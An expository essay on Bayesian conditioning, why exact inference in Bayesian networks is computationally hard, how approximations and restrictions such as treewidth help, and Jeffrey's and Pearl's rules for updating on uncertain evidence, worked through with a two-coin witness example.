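# Updating beliefs when exact Bayesian conditioning cannot be computed

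## What does exact Bayesian conditioning require, and what does it guarantee?

Bayesian conditioning is the standard rule for changing degrees of belief given new evidence. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Conditioning is one of the two core norms of Bayesian epistemology, the study of how strongly to believe things and how that strength should change. The other norm requires credences to behave like probabilities, which means that none is negative and that the credences in a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces some of the field's core ideas to a 1763 statistical paper by Thomas Bayes.

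An agent's credences before some piece of evidence arrives form the prior, and those afterwards form the posterior. If the agent learns that a proposition E is true, and learns nothing else, conditioning replaces each credence P(A) by

P(A|E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Possible worlds are complete descriptions of whatever the agent has opinions about. On learning E, the agent sets the probability of every world where E is false to zero and multiplies the other probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1. The factor is the same for every remaining world because learning E doesn't distinguish between them, so an agent who thought one of them twice as likely as another should still think so.

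Agents often cannot follow the formula. There may be far too many worlds to compute with, and some experiences provide no proposition to use as E. Substitutes exist for both situations, but judging them requires knowing what exact conditioning requires and guarantees.

### Two coins and a witness

Someone tosses two fair coins, X and Y, and covers them. A witness peeks and reports either "same" or "different". The witness is right 90% of the time, however the coins lie. That makes eight worlds:

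| X | Y | Report | Prior | Posterior after "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | same | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| heads | heads | different | 0.025 | 0 |
| heads | tails | same | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| heads | tails | different | 0.225 | 0 |
| tails | heads | same | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| tails | heads | different | 0.225 | 0 |
| tails | tails | same | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| tails | tails | different | 0.025 | 0 |

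The four worlds with the report "same" have a total prior of 0.5, so conditioning on that report doubles the probability of each. The coins match in two of these worlds, which have a total prior of 0.45, so P(coins match | report "same") = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the full table. It uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true: 0.9 for the report "same" if the coins match, and 0.1 if they do not. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of such products over all the hypotheses:

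(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The report leaves the credences that X and Y each landed heads at 0.5 and changes only how the coins relate. Before the report, seeing X would have revealed nothing about Y. Afterwards, seeing heads on X would raise the credence in heads on Y from 0.5 to 0.9. A method that tracks each coin separately cannot represent this dependence.

### How far the credences move

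Two measures of the distance between probability distributions will matter. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(Q‖P) = the sum over all worlds w of Q(w) ln(Q(w)/P(w)),

where a world with Q(w) = 0 adds nothing. Let P be the prior in the table and Q the posterior. Every surviving world has doubled, so each logarithm equals ln 2 and D(Q‖P) = ln 2, about 0.69. In general, conditioning on E produces a relative entropy of −ln P(E), which grows as the evidence gets more surprising.

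Relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions. Here D(P‖Q) is infinite because Q assigns zero probability to worlds that have positive probability under P. The two directions can differ even without zeros. Over just the four possible coin outcomes, the relative entropy is 0.37 from posterior to prior and 0.51 from prior to posterior.

Total variation distance, which is symmetric and easier to picture, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the coins alone, that event is a match, whose probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9, so the distance is 0.4. Over all eight worlds the distance is 0.5, because the probability that the witness says "same" goes from 0.5 to 1. An agent who uses one distribution in place of another will misprice a £1 bet by at most the total variation distance between them, in pounds.

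### What the rule presupposes

Conditioning needs a prior over every relevant possibility. It multiplies prior credences, so a possibility that starts with zero credence stays at zero. Suppose someone has bribed the witness to say "same" every time, and the agent gave that possibility no credence. The agent could hear "same" after fifty fresh tosses and would still treat the fifty-first report as 90% reliable. A credence of 1 also stays at 1 through all later conditioning, so an agent who conditions never forgets or retracts evidence.

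Bayesians have long disagreed about where the prior should come from. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, usually by spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. The dispute doesn't arise in the coin example because the set-up fixes all the numbers, but few real problems are specified so completely.

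The agent must also learn, with certainty, which cell of a known partition is true. A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, here {the witness says "same", the witness says "different"}. The agent is certain of what the witness said, and conditioning on that gives 0.9. It would be a mistake to condition on "the coins match", which would give 1, because the agent has not learned that with certainty.

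An agent can make subtler mistakes when the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose the witness always follows "same" with "and X is heads" when X is heads. The agent hears "same" and then silence. Conditioning on the proposition that the witness said "same" leaves her credence in heads on X at 0.5, but the silence proves that X is tails. She should have conditioned on having heard "same" *and nothing more*. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, generalized this into the rule that an agent who learns P should condition on the proposition that she learned P. This rule agrees with ordinary conditioning when the possible pieces of evidence form a partition and the agent is sure that whatever she learns will be true. Pettigrew (2020) credits Michael Rescorla with pointing out that the standard arguments for conditioning assume the agent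 is sure of this.

Finally, the agent has to compute the denominator P(E) by summing over every world where E holds. This is trivial with eight worlds, but 50 logically independent propositions give 2^50 worlds, more than a thousand trillion, and the lecture chapter *Bounded Rationality* calls 50 "an absurdly small number" for an agent that has to get around in the world. Besides storing a probability for each world, the agent has to know which worlds are logically possible. The same chapter gives the example of a prize for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that everyone accepts, so an agent with probabilistic credences would already be confident of it and would win the prize. Independence assumptions can shrink the table of probabilities a great deal, but they do not make exact conditioning feasible in general.

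### Six properties

The table lists six properties of conditioning that benefit an agent who meets all these demands, with a check of each on the coins. In the table, the Brier score is a penalty for inaccuracy equal to the squared gap between a credence and the truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Regret is a learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight.

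| Property | Definition | Check on the coins |
|---|---|---|
| Rigidity | The update leaves credences conditional on each cell of the evidence partition unchanged | Conditional on the report "same", the credence in a match is 0.9 both before and after the agent hears it |
| Order independence | The same evidence leads to the same final credences in whatever order it arrives | "Same" and then "X is heads", or the reverse: two heads end at 0.9 either way |
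| Martingale property | The present credence equals the expected future credence | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| No sure loss to a bookmaker | No set of bets, each acceptable at the time of the offer, loses money whatever happens | A £1 ticket on a match costs £0.50 now and resells at £0.90 or £0.10: a gain of £0.40 or a loss of £0.40 |
| Highest expected accuracy | By the agent's own prior, no other plan for responding to the evidence has a better expected score | Moving to 0.9 after "same" has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09; moving to 0.8 has 0.10 |
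| Regret guarantee | Total log loss stays within a fixed margin of the best hypothesis's, even if every hypothesis is false | After one report of "same", regret is 0.69 − 0.11, about 0.59; the margin is ln 2, about 0.69 |

Conditioning on E amounts to becoming certain of E while keeping credences conditional on E fixed, a requirement called rigidity. If the new credence in E is 1, the new credence in any A equals the new credence in A conditional on E. Rigidity makes this equal to the old P(A|E), which is the conditioning formula. An update rule can also keep rigidity without requiring certainty.

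Conditioning is order independent because conditioning on E and then on F gives A the probability P(A and E and F) / P(E and F), and "E and F" is equivalent to "F and E".

The martingale property takes two lines to prove. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the cells of the partition. The expected future credence in A is

Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) P(A|Eᵢ) = Σᵢ P(A and Eᵢ)

= P(A), since exactly one of the cells is true.

An agent who plans to condition cannot expect the evidence to raise or lower her credence on average. If she expects the evidence to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident now.

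Bas van Fraassen showed a converse, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports. An agent who becomes certain of her evidence and keeps the martingale property for every proposition must be conditioning. Suppose that her present credences P are some weighted average of her possible future credences Pᵢ, with weights λᵢ, and that each Pᵢ assigns probability 1 to its cell Eᵢ. Then only Pᵢ assigns any credence to "A and Eᵢ", so P(A and Eᵢ) = λᵢPᵢ(A). Substituting Eᵢ for A gives λᵢ = P(Eᵢ), and dividing by it gives Pᵢ(A) = P(A|Eᵢ). An agent who replaces conditioning with a rule that takes less computation must therefore give up either certainty in her evidence or the martingale property for some propositions.

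The regret guarantee differs in that it does not assume that the prior is correct. If the hypotheses "match" and "no match" each have prior ½ and the witness reports repeatedly, the agent's total log loss will never exceed that of the better hypothesis by more than −ln ½ = ln 2, even if someone secretly turns a coin over between reports.

### The argument from accuracy

Conditioning protects an agent from accepting sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. The other reason usually given today for conditioning is that, judged by her own probabilities, it is the best way to get close to the truth.

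On the coins one can see this directly. Suppose the agent plans to adopt some credence q in a match after "same", and 1 − q after "different". The expected Brier penalty, by her prior, is

0.9(1 − q)² + 0.1q² = 0.09 + (q − 0.9)².

The minimum is at q = 0.9, which is what conditioning recommends. Jumping to certainty costs 0.10, and ignoring the witness costs 0.25.

Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved the general result in *Justifying conditionalisation*. Their proof requires the measure of accuracy to be strictly proper, which means that when expected scores are calculated with any probability function, that function's own expected score is higher than any other's. The following outline of the proof is based on Pettigrew (2012), *Bayesian epistemology III*. For any cell Eᵢ, the conditional credence function P(·|Eᵢ) is itself a probability function, so by strict propriety its expected score,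 calculated with P(·|Eᵢ), is higher than that of any alternative the agent might adopt on learning Eᵢ. Weighting these expected scores by P(Eᵢ) and summing over the cells gives each plan's expected score under the prior. Conditioning therefore has a higher expected score than any plan that differs from it in a cell with positive credence. Peter Brown's 1976 argument has the same structure but uses practical utility instead of accuracy. It shows that if the agent will have to act after the evidence is in, no other plan has a higher expected payoff than conditioning.

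Much depends on the measure being strictly proper. If the penalty is the plain gap between credence and truth instead of the squared gap, the expected penalty is 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q, which is lowest at q = 1. The agent should then become certain of a match on the word of a witness who errs one time in ten. This looks like a reason to reject the measure, and James Joyce has offered a principled argument for doing so. Under an improper measure, some probability function does not uniquely minimise expected penalty as calculated with its own probabilities, so it could never be the only rational response to a body of evidence. But Joyce holds that every probability function is the only rational response to some body of evidence. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument, and Pettigrew has defended it.

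The theorem evaluates plans by the agent's prior credences, before she has the evidence. Once she has learned E, those credences are out of date, so it takes a further premise to show that she must still carry out the plan that was best according to them. The theorem also assumes that she should maximise expected accuracy, which some decision theorists deny. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow show that if a risk-sensitive norm replaces this one, and strict propriety is changed to match, the best plan is an updating rule other than conditioning.

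*An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew and Briggs 2018) shows, without using expectations, that if an agent's prior and updating plan do not fit together as conditioning requires, some other pair of prior and plan is more accurate in every possible world, when the scores of the prior and the posterior are added. In the coin example, suppose an agent has the prior from the table but plans to move her credence in a match only to 0.8 after a report of "same" and only to 0.2 after "different". When her credences over the four combinations of match or mismatch with "same" or "different" are scored, her total Brier penalty is 0.590 if the witness is right and 2.590 if the witness is wrong. Another agent, who thinks the witness is right 83% of the time and conditions on the report, has lower penalties in both cases, 0.587 and 2.567.

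The agent in the example could repair the fault by moving to 0.9 or by trusting the witness less to begin with, and dominance gives no reason to prefer either. Pettigrew and Briggs accept this. They compare the agent to someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, has second thoughts, and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. Never buying the tickets would certainly have been better, but changing one's mind is not irrational. Their objection is to combining a prior with a plan that does not fit it. A sceptic can also refuse to add up accuracy across times, and Pettigrew and Briggs do not claim to have an answer that would persuade such a sceptic.

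### Two ways for conditioning to fail

All these arguments assume that P(·|E) exists and that the agent can compute it. Either assumption can fail, and the two failures call for different remedies.

Sometimes the posterior exists but the agent cannot compute it. With a thousand coins instead of two, and witnesses reporting on various pairs, the prior and the reports still determine a single correct posterior, but writing it out as a table takes 2^1000 rows. Because the exact posterior exists, we can ask how far an approximation is from it, in relative entropy or total variation distance, and what consequences the error has. Variational updating approximates the exact posterior by searching a tractable family of distributions for the member with the least relative entropy to it.

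In other cases exact conditioning is impossible however much computing power the agent has. Suppose she glimpses the coins in bad light instead of hearing a witness, and comes away 70% confident that they match. No proposition she had an opinion about beforehand describes what she saw, so there is no E to condition on and no P(·|E) to approximate. Jeffrey conditioning takes the new credences in a partition as its input and keeps rigidity. Minimum relative entropy updating accepts a wider class of constraints and moves to the nearest distribution that satisfies them. Imaging moves the credence of each world where E is false to the most similar world or worlds where E is true. It is better suited to working out what would be the case if E were true than to deciding what to believe on learning E. The dispute over these rules is about what the right answer is, which comes before the question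 of how closely to approximate it.

The two failures are not fully distinct. Jason Konek has argued that after the glimpse the agent can point to the experience, say "I learned *that*", and work out how likely such an experience would have been if the coins matched and if they did not. She would then have an E to condition on. But she would have to produce likelihoods for an experience she could not have described beforehand, and a limited agent may well find that harder than computing the sum over worlds.

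## Why can exact conditioning not be computed in general, and does approximation help?

A thousand coins can land in 2^1000 ways, but a Bayesian network can store a prior over them without listing them all. It is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from the variables that directly affect it, called its parents, and never form a loop. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a world is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. In the two-coins example, arrows run from X and from Y to the report. The world where both coins land heads and the witness says "same" has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225, as before. For a thousand coins in a row, with a witness for each pair of neighbours, the tables hold only 4,996 numbers.

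So storage need not be the obstacle. But conditioning also requires a sum over worlds, and it is not obvious that there is always a shortcut for computing it.

### A posterior that counts solutions

"The coins match" is a formula of propositional logic. If X stands for "coin X landed heads" and Y for "coin Y landed heads", the formula is

(X or not Y) and (not X or Y).

Two of the four ways the coins can land satisfy it, so its prior probability is p = 2/4. When a witness who is right 90% of the time reports that the formula is true, the posterior is

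q = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)), which rearranges to p = 0.1q / (0.9 − 0.8q).

If we add a third fair coin, Z, and the further condition "(Y or Z)", the posterior after the same report is 0.84375. Someone who knew only that number could work back to p = 0.375, then multiply by eight, the number of possible outcomes, to learn that the longer formula has exactly three solutions.

The same trick works for every formula. Each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable whose parents are the parts it applies to and whose probability table is its truth table. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) uses this construction. For a formula with n variables, the variable at the top is true with probability (number of solutions)/2^n. The network is only about as large as the formula, so a fast way to compute posteriors would also let us quickly count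 the solutions of any formula.

"Fast" here means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. The satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a formula has any solution, is NP-hard. Complexity theorists generally believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it.

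Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The construction above shows why, since the top variable has a probability above zero only if the formula has a solution. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1996), Roth proved that counting solutions is intractable even for very restricted formulas, including those that never use "not". Such a formula is easy to solve by making every variable true, but Roth showed that even approximately counting its solutions is hard.

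### What an approximation can guarantee

The difficulty of approximation depends on how error is measured. An estimate has absolute error at most ε if it lies within ε of the true probability, and relative error at most ε if it lies within a factor of 1 + ε. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error but is useless in relative terms. The difficulty also depends on whether the agent wants a marginal probability, with no evidence to take into account, or a conditional one.

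| | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | Tractable by random sampling, unless ε has to be tiny | NP-hard for every ε |
| Conditional probability | NP-hard for every ε below ½ | NP-hard for every ε |

To estimate a marginal probability, the agent can simulate the network from the top down by tossing the coins, generating each report from its table, and noting whether the event happened. By Chebyshev's inequality, the event's frequency over 50,000 runs will be within 0.01 of its true probability at least 95% of the time, however large the network is. Bounding the relative error is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability, because an estimate within any factor of the true probability must distinguish zero from every positive number.

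Conditioning on evidence makes even absolute error hard to control. Suppose a bell rings if n fair coins satisfy some formula, or if a rare event J occurs, which has probability 2^(−2n). An agent hears the bell and must estimate the probability that J occurred. If the formula has no solution, only J can have rung the bell, so her credence in J should be 1. If the formula has at least one solution, the prior probability of the bell ringing was at least 2^(−n), so her credence in J should be at most 2^(−2n) / 2^(−n) = 2^(−n), which is already below 0.001 with ten coins. She could therefore determine whether the formula has a solution from an estimate with an error as large as 0.4.

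Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard for every absolute error below ½. According to Kwisthout, their proof needs only one piece of evidence and at most three parents per variable. Answering "½" to every question guarantees an error of at most ½, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller error on all networks unless P = NP. This limit applies to any fast substitute for conditioning, including variational updating. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a fast randomized algorithm with a high chance of achieving a smaller error would make all of NP solvable in randomized polynomial time, which complexity theorists also doubt.

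Approximation partly helps an agent that has a good satisfiability solver. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) examined several relaxed versions of the counting problem that still guarantee a bounded error, and found that most are no easier in the worst case. The exception among those already in use was an estimate that is probably within a given factor of the true count. A randomized algorithm can produce this estimate in polynomial time if each call to the solver counts as a single step. Huggins therefore overstates Roth's result in describing relative approximation as #P-complete, that is, as hard as exact counting. The solver itself can take exponential time, but the estimate is still useful because satisfiability solvers have become very good on the formulas that come up in practice.

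### Rare evidence

The obvious way to sample from a posterior is to simulate the network as before and throw away every run that disagrees with the evidence E. Max Henrion described this method, rejection sampling, in 1986. On average, the agent needs 1/P(E) runs to get one she can keep. In the two-coins example, she keeps half of the runs.

Now suppose twenty witnesses report on twenty separate pairs of coins, and all of them say "same". The probability of this evidence is 2^(−20), so the agent discards about a million runs for each one she keeps. With fifty witnesses, she discards more than a thousand trillion. The posterior is still simple, since each pair matches with probability 0.9 independently of the others. The sampler fails because the evidence is so improbable. The number of runs per usable sample is the exponential of the relative entropy that conditioning produces. An agent who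 takes in a lot of detail will always have this problem, because any particular long series of reports was improbable beforehand.

Better samplers avoid much of the waste. Markov chain methods, for instance, move only among worlds that fit the evidence. But they can take exponentially long to converge, and an agent who stops early has no general guarantee that her estimate is close. She may not even be able to tell how long to run a sampler. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that the number of samples required for a given relative error is finite only if the target probability is above zero, and deciding whether it is above zero is NP-hard.

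### Approximation or restriction?

Many cognitive scientists model perception, language learning and reasoning as Bayesian inference. When critics object that this inference is intractable, a common reply is that the brain only approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this reply fails as it stands. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the most probable assignment of true or false to all the hypotheses, given the evidence. This is NP-hard. Finding an assignment whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard, as is finding one whose probability is at least q, for any q strictly between 0 and 1.

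They grant that approximate algorithms often run fast and do well, but argue that this happens only on inputs for which the computation is tractable anyway. On this view, the restriction to those inputs, rather than the approximation, makes the problem manageable, so a modeller who claims tractability should state the restriction and show that it suffices.

This seems right as a point about guarantees. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, not how often hard cases occur, so an agent who seldom meets one could do well with a method that has no guarantee. But she would then be relying on a fact about her environment, and Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij want modellers to spell out this sort of assumption.

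### Restrictions that work

The best-known restriction concerns treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. The first step in finding it is to link every two parents that share a child and drop the arrowheads. The second is to add links until every loop of more than three variables has a shortcut across it, choosing them to keep the largest group of mutually linked variables as small as possible. The treewidth is the size of that group minus one.

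The treewidth is 2 for two coins and a report, and it is still 2 for a thousand coins in a row with a witness for each pair of neighbours, because the links form a chain of triangles. The standard exact method, the junction-tree algorithm, works through the groups of variables one at a time and passes on only the sums that the next group needs. In the row of coins, no table has more than 2^3 = 8 entries, so the agent can condition exactly on all 999 reports in a few thousand small steps. If about as many coins are arranged in a 32-by-32 grid, again with a witness for each pair of neighbours, the treewidth rises to 32 and the tables can have up to 2^33 entries, more than eight billion. If a thousand coins have a witness for every pair, the treewidth is 999, and the method is no better than listing every combination.

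Other restrictions make approximation tractable without limiting treewidth. Rejection sampling works if the evidence is not too improbable and the agent can tolerate a moderate absolute error. Even with a thousand coins and a witness for every pair, an agent who hears just one report keeps half her runs, so she can approximate the answer where the junction-tree algorithm is infeasible.

Dagum and Luby found another restriction in 1997, which excludes variables that their parents almost determine. For each value of a variable, they divide its highest probability as the parents vary by its lowest. This ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the witness, but infinite for a logical "and", because the lowest probability is zero. If the ratios are bounded and there are only a few pieces of evidence, sampling can achieve a small relative error efficiently. The limit on evidence matters too, because Kwisthout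 reports that with unlimited evidence the problem is NP-hard again, however small the ratios are. Intuitively, many noisy reports of the same fact are together almost as good as one certain report.

### Is low treewidth necessary?

Until recently there was a strong argument that exact inference needs low treewidth. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) showed how to turn any constraint-satisfaction problem (find values for some variables that respect a list of pairwise constraints) into a Bayesian network whose treewidth is only a small constant higher. Dániel Marx had already shown that such problems take a long time to solve when the treewidth is high. It followed that the running time of any algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks must grow roughly like the network's size raised to the power w/log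 w, where w is the treewidth.

Marx's result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas that join clauses of three variables (or their negations) with "and". Under the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 1 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least c^n steps in the worst case. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, as the 2010 paper noted.

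The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it. For n variables and m clauses, the running time is a polynomial in n + m times 2^O(n log log n / √log n), so the exponent grows more slowly than n (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). An internal Claude model had found another such algorithm on 16 October, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

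Both algorithms also count solutions, which is what a posterior query requires. If each variable in a network has few values and few parents, and the probabilities take only a few digits to write, one can rewrite the network as a formula about fair coin flips whose number of variables is proportional to the network's. Exact posteriors in such networks can therefore, in principle, be computed in less than exponential time.

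The 2010 lower bound has therefore lost its support, and so have the similar bounds for approximating the most probable explanation in Kwisthout (2015), *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*. The bounds may still be true. A weaker lower bound doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, studied networks of yes-or-no variables whose links have no direction. They showed that, for any family of such networks, the time for exact inference grows faster than any power of the treewidth. Their proof assumes that satisfiability stays hard even with a specially designed algorithm for each input size, and it uses a conjecture about graphs that Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved.

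The refutation also does not make inference tractable on networks of high treewidth. The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, and the hardness results of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby assume only that P differs from NP.

OpenAI's algorithm makes no difference to an agent with a real computer. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a formula has to be before the algorithm does anything other than try every combination. For the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. The version in an appendix, which achieves the stated running time, searches exhaustively for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Given a formula about a thousand coins, either version would go through all 2^1000 ways they can land.

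## How should an agent update on evidence that is itself uncertain?

Suppose the witness stands behind a closed door, and the agent hears one muffled word that she is 80% confident was "same". Like the glimpse in bad light, this experience gives her nothing to condition on. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who published the standard rule for such cases in 1965, thought that much ordinary learning works this way. In *The Art of Learning*, Konek adapts one of Jeffrey's examples, in which a pathologist looks at stained cells through a microscope and becomes fairly confident of a diagnosis without knowing which features of the cells she is responding to.

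### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's rule follows from two assumptions. Experience gives the agent new credences q₁, …, qₙ in the cells E₁, …, Eₙ of a partition, and the update is rigid, so her credences conditional on each cell stay as they were. The first line below holds for any probability function, and rigidity gives the second:

new(A) = Σᵢ new(A|Eᵢ) qᵢ

= Σᵢ P(A|Eᵢ) qᵢ.

For the muffled report the cells are "same" and "different", and the new credence in a match is

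0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The agent multiplies the probability of every world where the report is "same" by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and of every world where it is "different" by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Conditioning on "same" is the special case where the factors are 2 and 0.

In *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982), Diaconis and Zabell say the rule applies only if the agent judges that rigidity holds. Rigidity is plausible here because the muffled word is evidence about the coins only through what the witness said. But if the agent thinks the witness sounds more excited when both coins land heads, the tone of voice is evidence about the coins even given the report, and a two-cell partition is too coarse.

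With Jeffrey's rule, the agent gives up certainty in her evidence but can keep the martingale property. If q is her new credence in "same", her new credence in a match is 0.1 + 0.8q. So if she expects q to average 0.5, she also expects her credence in a match to average 0.5, its current value.

### A credence or a likelihood ratio

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a rule in which the agent instead judges how many times more probable her experience would be if the witness had said "same" than if the witness had said "different". She then multiplies her odds that the witness said "same" by that ratio. The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. In a Bayesian network, this is equivalent to adding a variable for the experience, with an arrow to it from the report, and conditioning on the new variable as usual.

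If the ratio for the muffled word is 4:1, even odds become 4:1, a credence of 0.8, and the credence in a match is again 0.74. The rules give different results when the same input arrives twice. Setting the credence in "same" to 0.8 a second time changes nothing. Applying the 4:1 ratio a second time raises the odds to 16:1, which puts the credence in "same" at 16/17, about 0.94, and the credence in a match at 0.85.

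Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's rule also differ after a single input if the prior is not even. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have. A test is positive for 90% of those with the disease and 5% of those without it. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive. The probability of disease is about 15% given a positive result and 0.1% given a negative one, so Jeffrey's rule yields 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 12%. Pearl's rule, with the 80% and 20% used as likelihoods, yields 3%. This is lower because only about 6% of all tests are positive, so a likelihood ratio of 4:1 raises the credence in a positive result only to 20%.

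Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as *correction*, in which the agent adjusts to a situation that differs from what she predicted, and Pearl's as *improvement*, in which she adds new information to what she already believed. Jeffrey's rule leaves her beliefs unchanged when the input matches her predictions, while Pearl's does so when the input's likelihoods are all equal. Jacobs admits that this terminology is vague and doesn't settle which rule to use in a given case.

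The right answer depends on what the 80% already includes. If the reader of the test has taken into account how rare positive results are, 80% is her final credence in a positive result, and the answer is 12%. If 80% reflects only how the slip of paper looked, she still has to combine it with the prior, and the answer is 3%. Either input can be converted into the other. For example, raising the credence in a positive result from 6% to 80% takes a likelihood ratio of about 64:1, and with that ratio Pearl's rule also gives 12%. Both rules spread a change in the credence in the test result to the disease in the same way, so their answers differ only because of the size of that change.

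### Fitting observed frequencies

Sometimes the 80% is a frequency. Suppose there are many pairs of coins, the agent estimates that half of them match, and the witness clearly reports "same" for 80% of them. The agent had predicted that the witness would say "same" for 50%. Jeffrey's rule raises her estimate of the proportion of matches to 0.74, so she would now predict "same" 69% of the time. The relative entropy from the observed frequencies to the predicted ones falls from 0.193 to 0.030.

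Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, proved that Jeffrey's rule never increases this relative entropy. Pearl's rule instead guarantees that the expected value of the likelihoods the agent supplies never falls. Jacobs also showed that neither rule has the other's guarantee in general.

Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, found a shorter proof. Since the observed frequencies are fixed, lowering the relative entropy is the same as raising the average log-likelihood of the observations. The gain from a Jeffrey update is the sum of two relative entropies, neither of which can be negative. One is D(new‖old) for the estimated proportion of matches, which is 0.120 in the example. The other is D(old‖new) for the probability of a match given a report, averaged over the reports, which is 0.043.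 They add up to the fall of 0.163.

The proof relies on the fact that Jeffrey's rule is a single step of the EM (expectation–maximization) algorithm, a standard method for estimating quantities that cannot be observed directly. The agent can take further steps by using each estimate as the prior for another calculation with the same frequencies. Her estimate then rises from 0.74 to 0.82 and approaches 0.875, the proportion of matches that would produce exactly 80% reports of "same". It approaches 0.875 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, so an agent who keeps going eventually discards her prior. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use Jeffrey's rule to fit the frequencies in a population, but a weaker reason to use it to decide what to believe about one pair of coins after one muffled word.

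### When the order matters

The order of updates doesn't matter with conditioning, but it seems to matter with Jeffrey's rule. Suppose the agent also glimpses the coins in bad light. One experience sets her credence in "same" to 0.8, and the other sets her credence in a match to 0.6.

| | Credence in "same" | Credence in a match |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report first | 0.8 | 0.74 |
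| … then glimpse | 0.707 | 0.6 |
| Glimpse first | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| … then report | 0.8 | 0.773 |

Each update sets one credence and changes the other, so only the credence set last keeps its assigned value. Diaconis and Zabell proved that two updates of this kind commute exactly when neither changes the credences that the other sets. For example, the agent could move its credence in heads to 0.7 for coin X and 0.6 for coin Y in either order, because the coins are independent.

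The glimpses in the two halves of the table cannot be the same experience, so this order dependence is not the fatal flaw some philosophers took it to be. When the glimpse comes after the report, it lowers the credence in a match from 0.74 to 0.6, so the coins must have looked more like a mismatch. When it comes first, it raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.6, so they must have looked more like a match. The new credence reflects all of the agent's evidence, so it is a poor record of what she learned from the latest experience. Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* reports that Rudolf Carnap made essentially this point in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s.

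In 1978 Hartry Field proposed a better record, based on how much the experience changes the odds. The *Bayes factor* is the new odds divided by the old odds. If the muffled word always has a Bayes factor of 4 for "same" and the glimpse always has one of 1.5 for a match, the agent ends at 0.847 for "same" and 0.810 for a match, whichever experience comes first. In *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002), Wagner showed that the order doesn't affect the result if each experience has the same Bayes factors in both orders, and that, under a mild condition on the prior, nothing else guarantees this. Pearl's rule also multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so whether order matters depends on which number the agent holds fixed from one situation to another.

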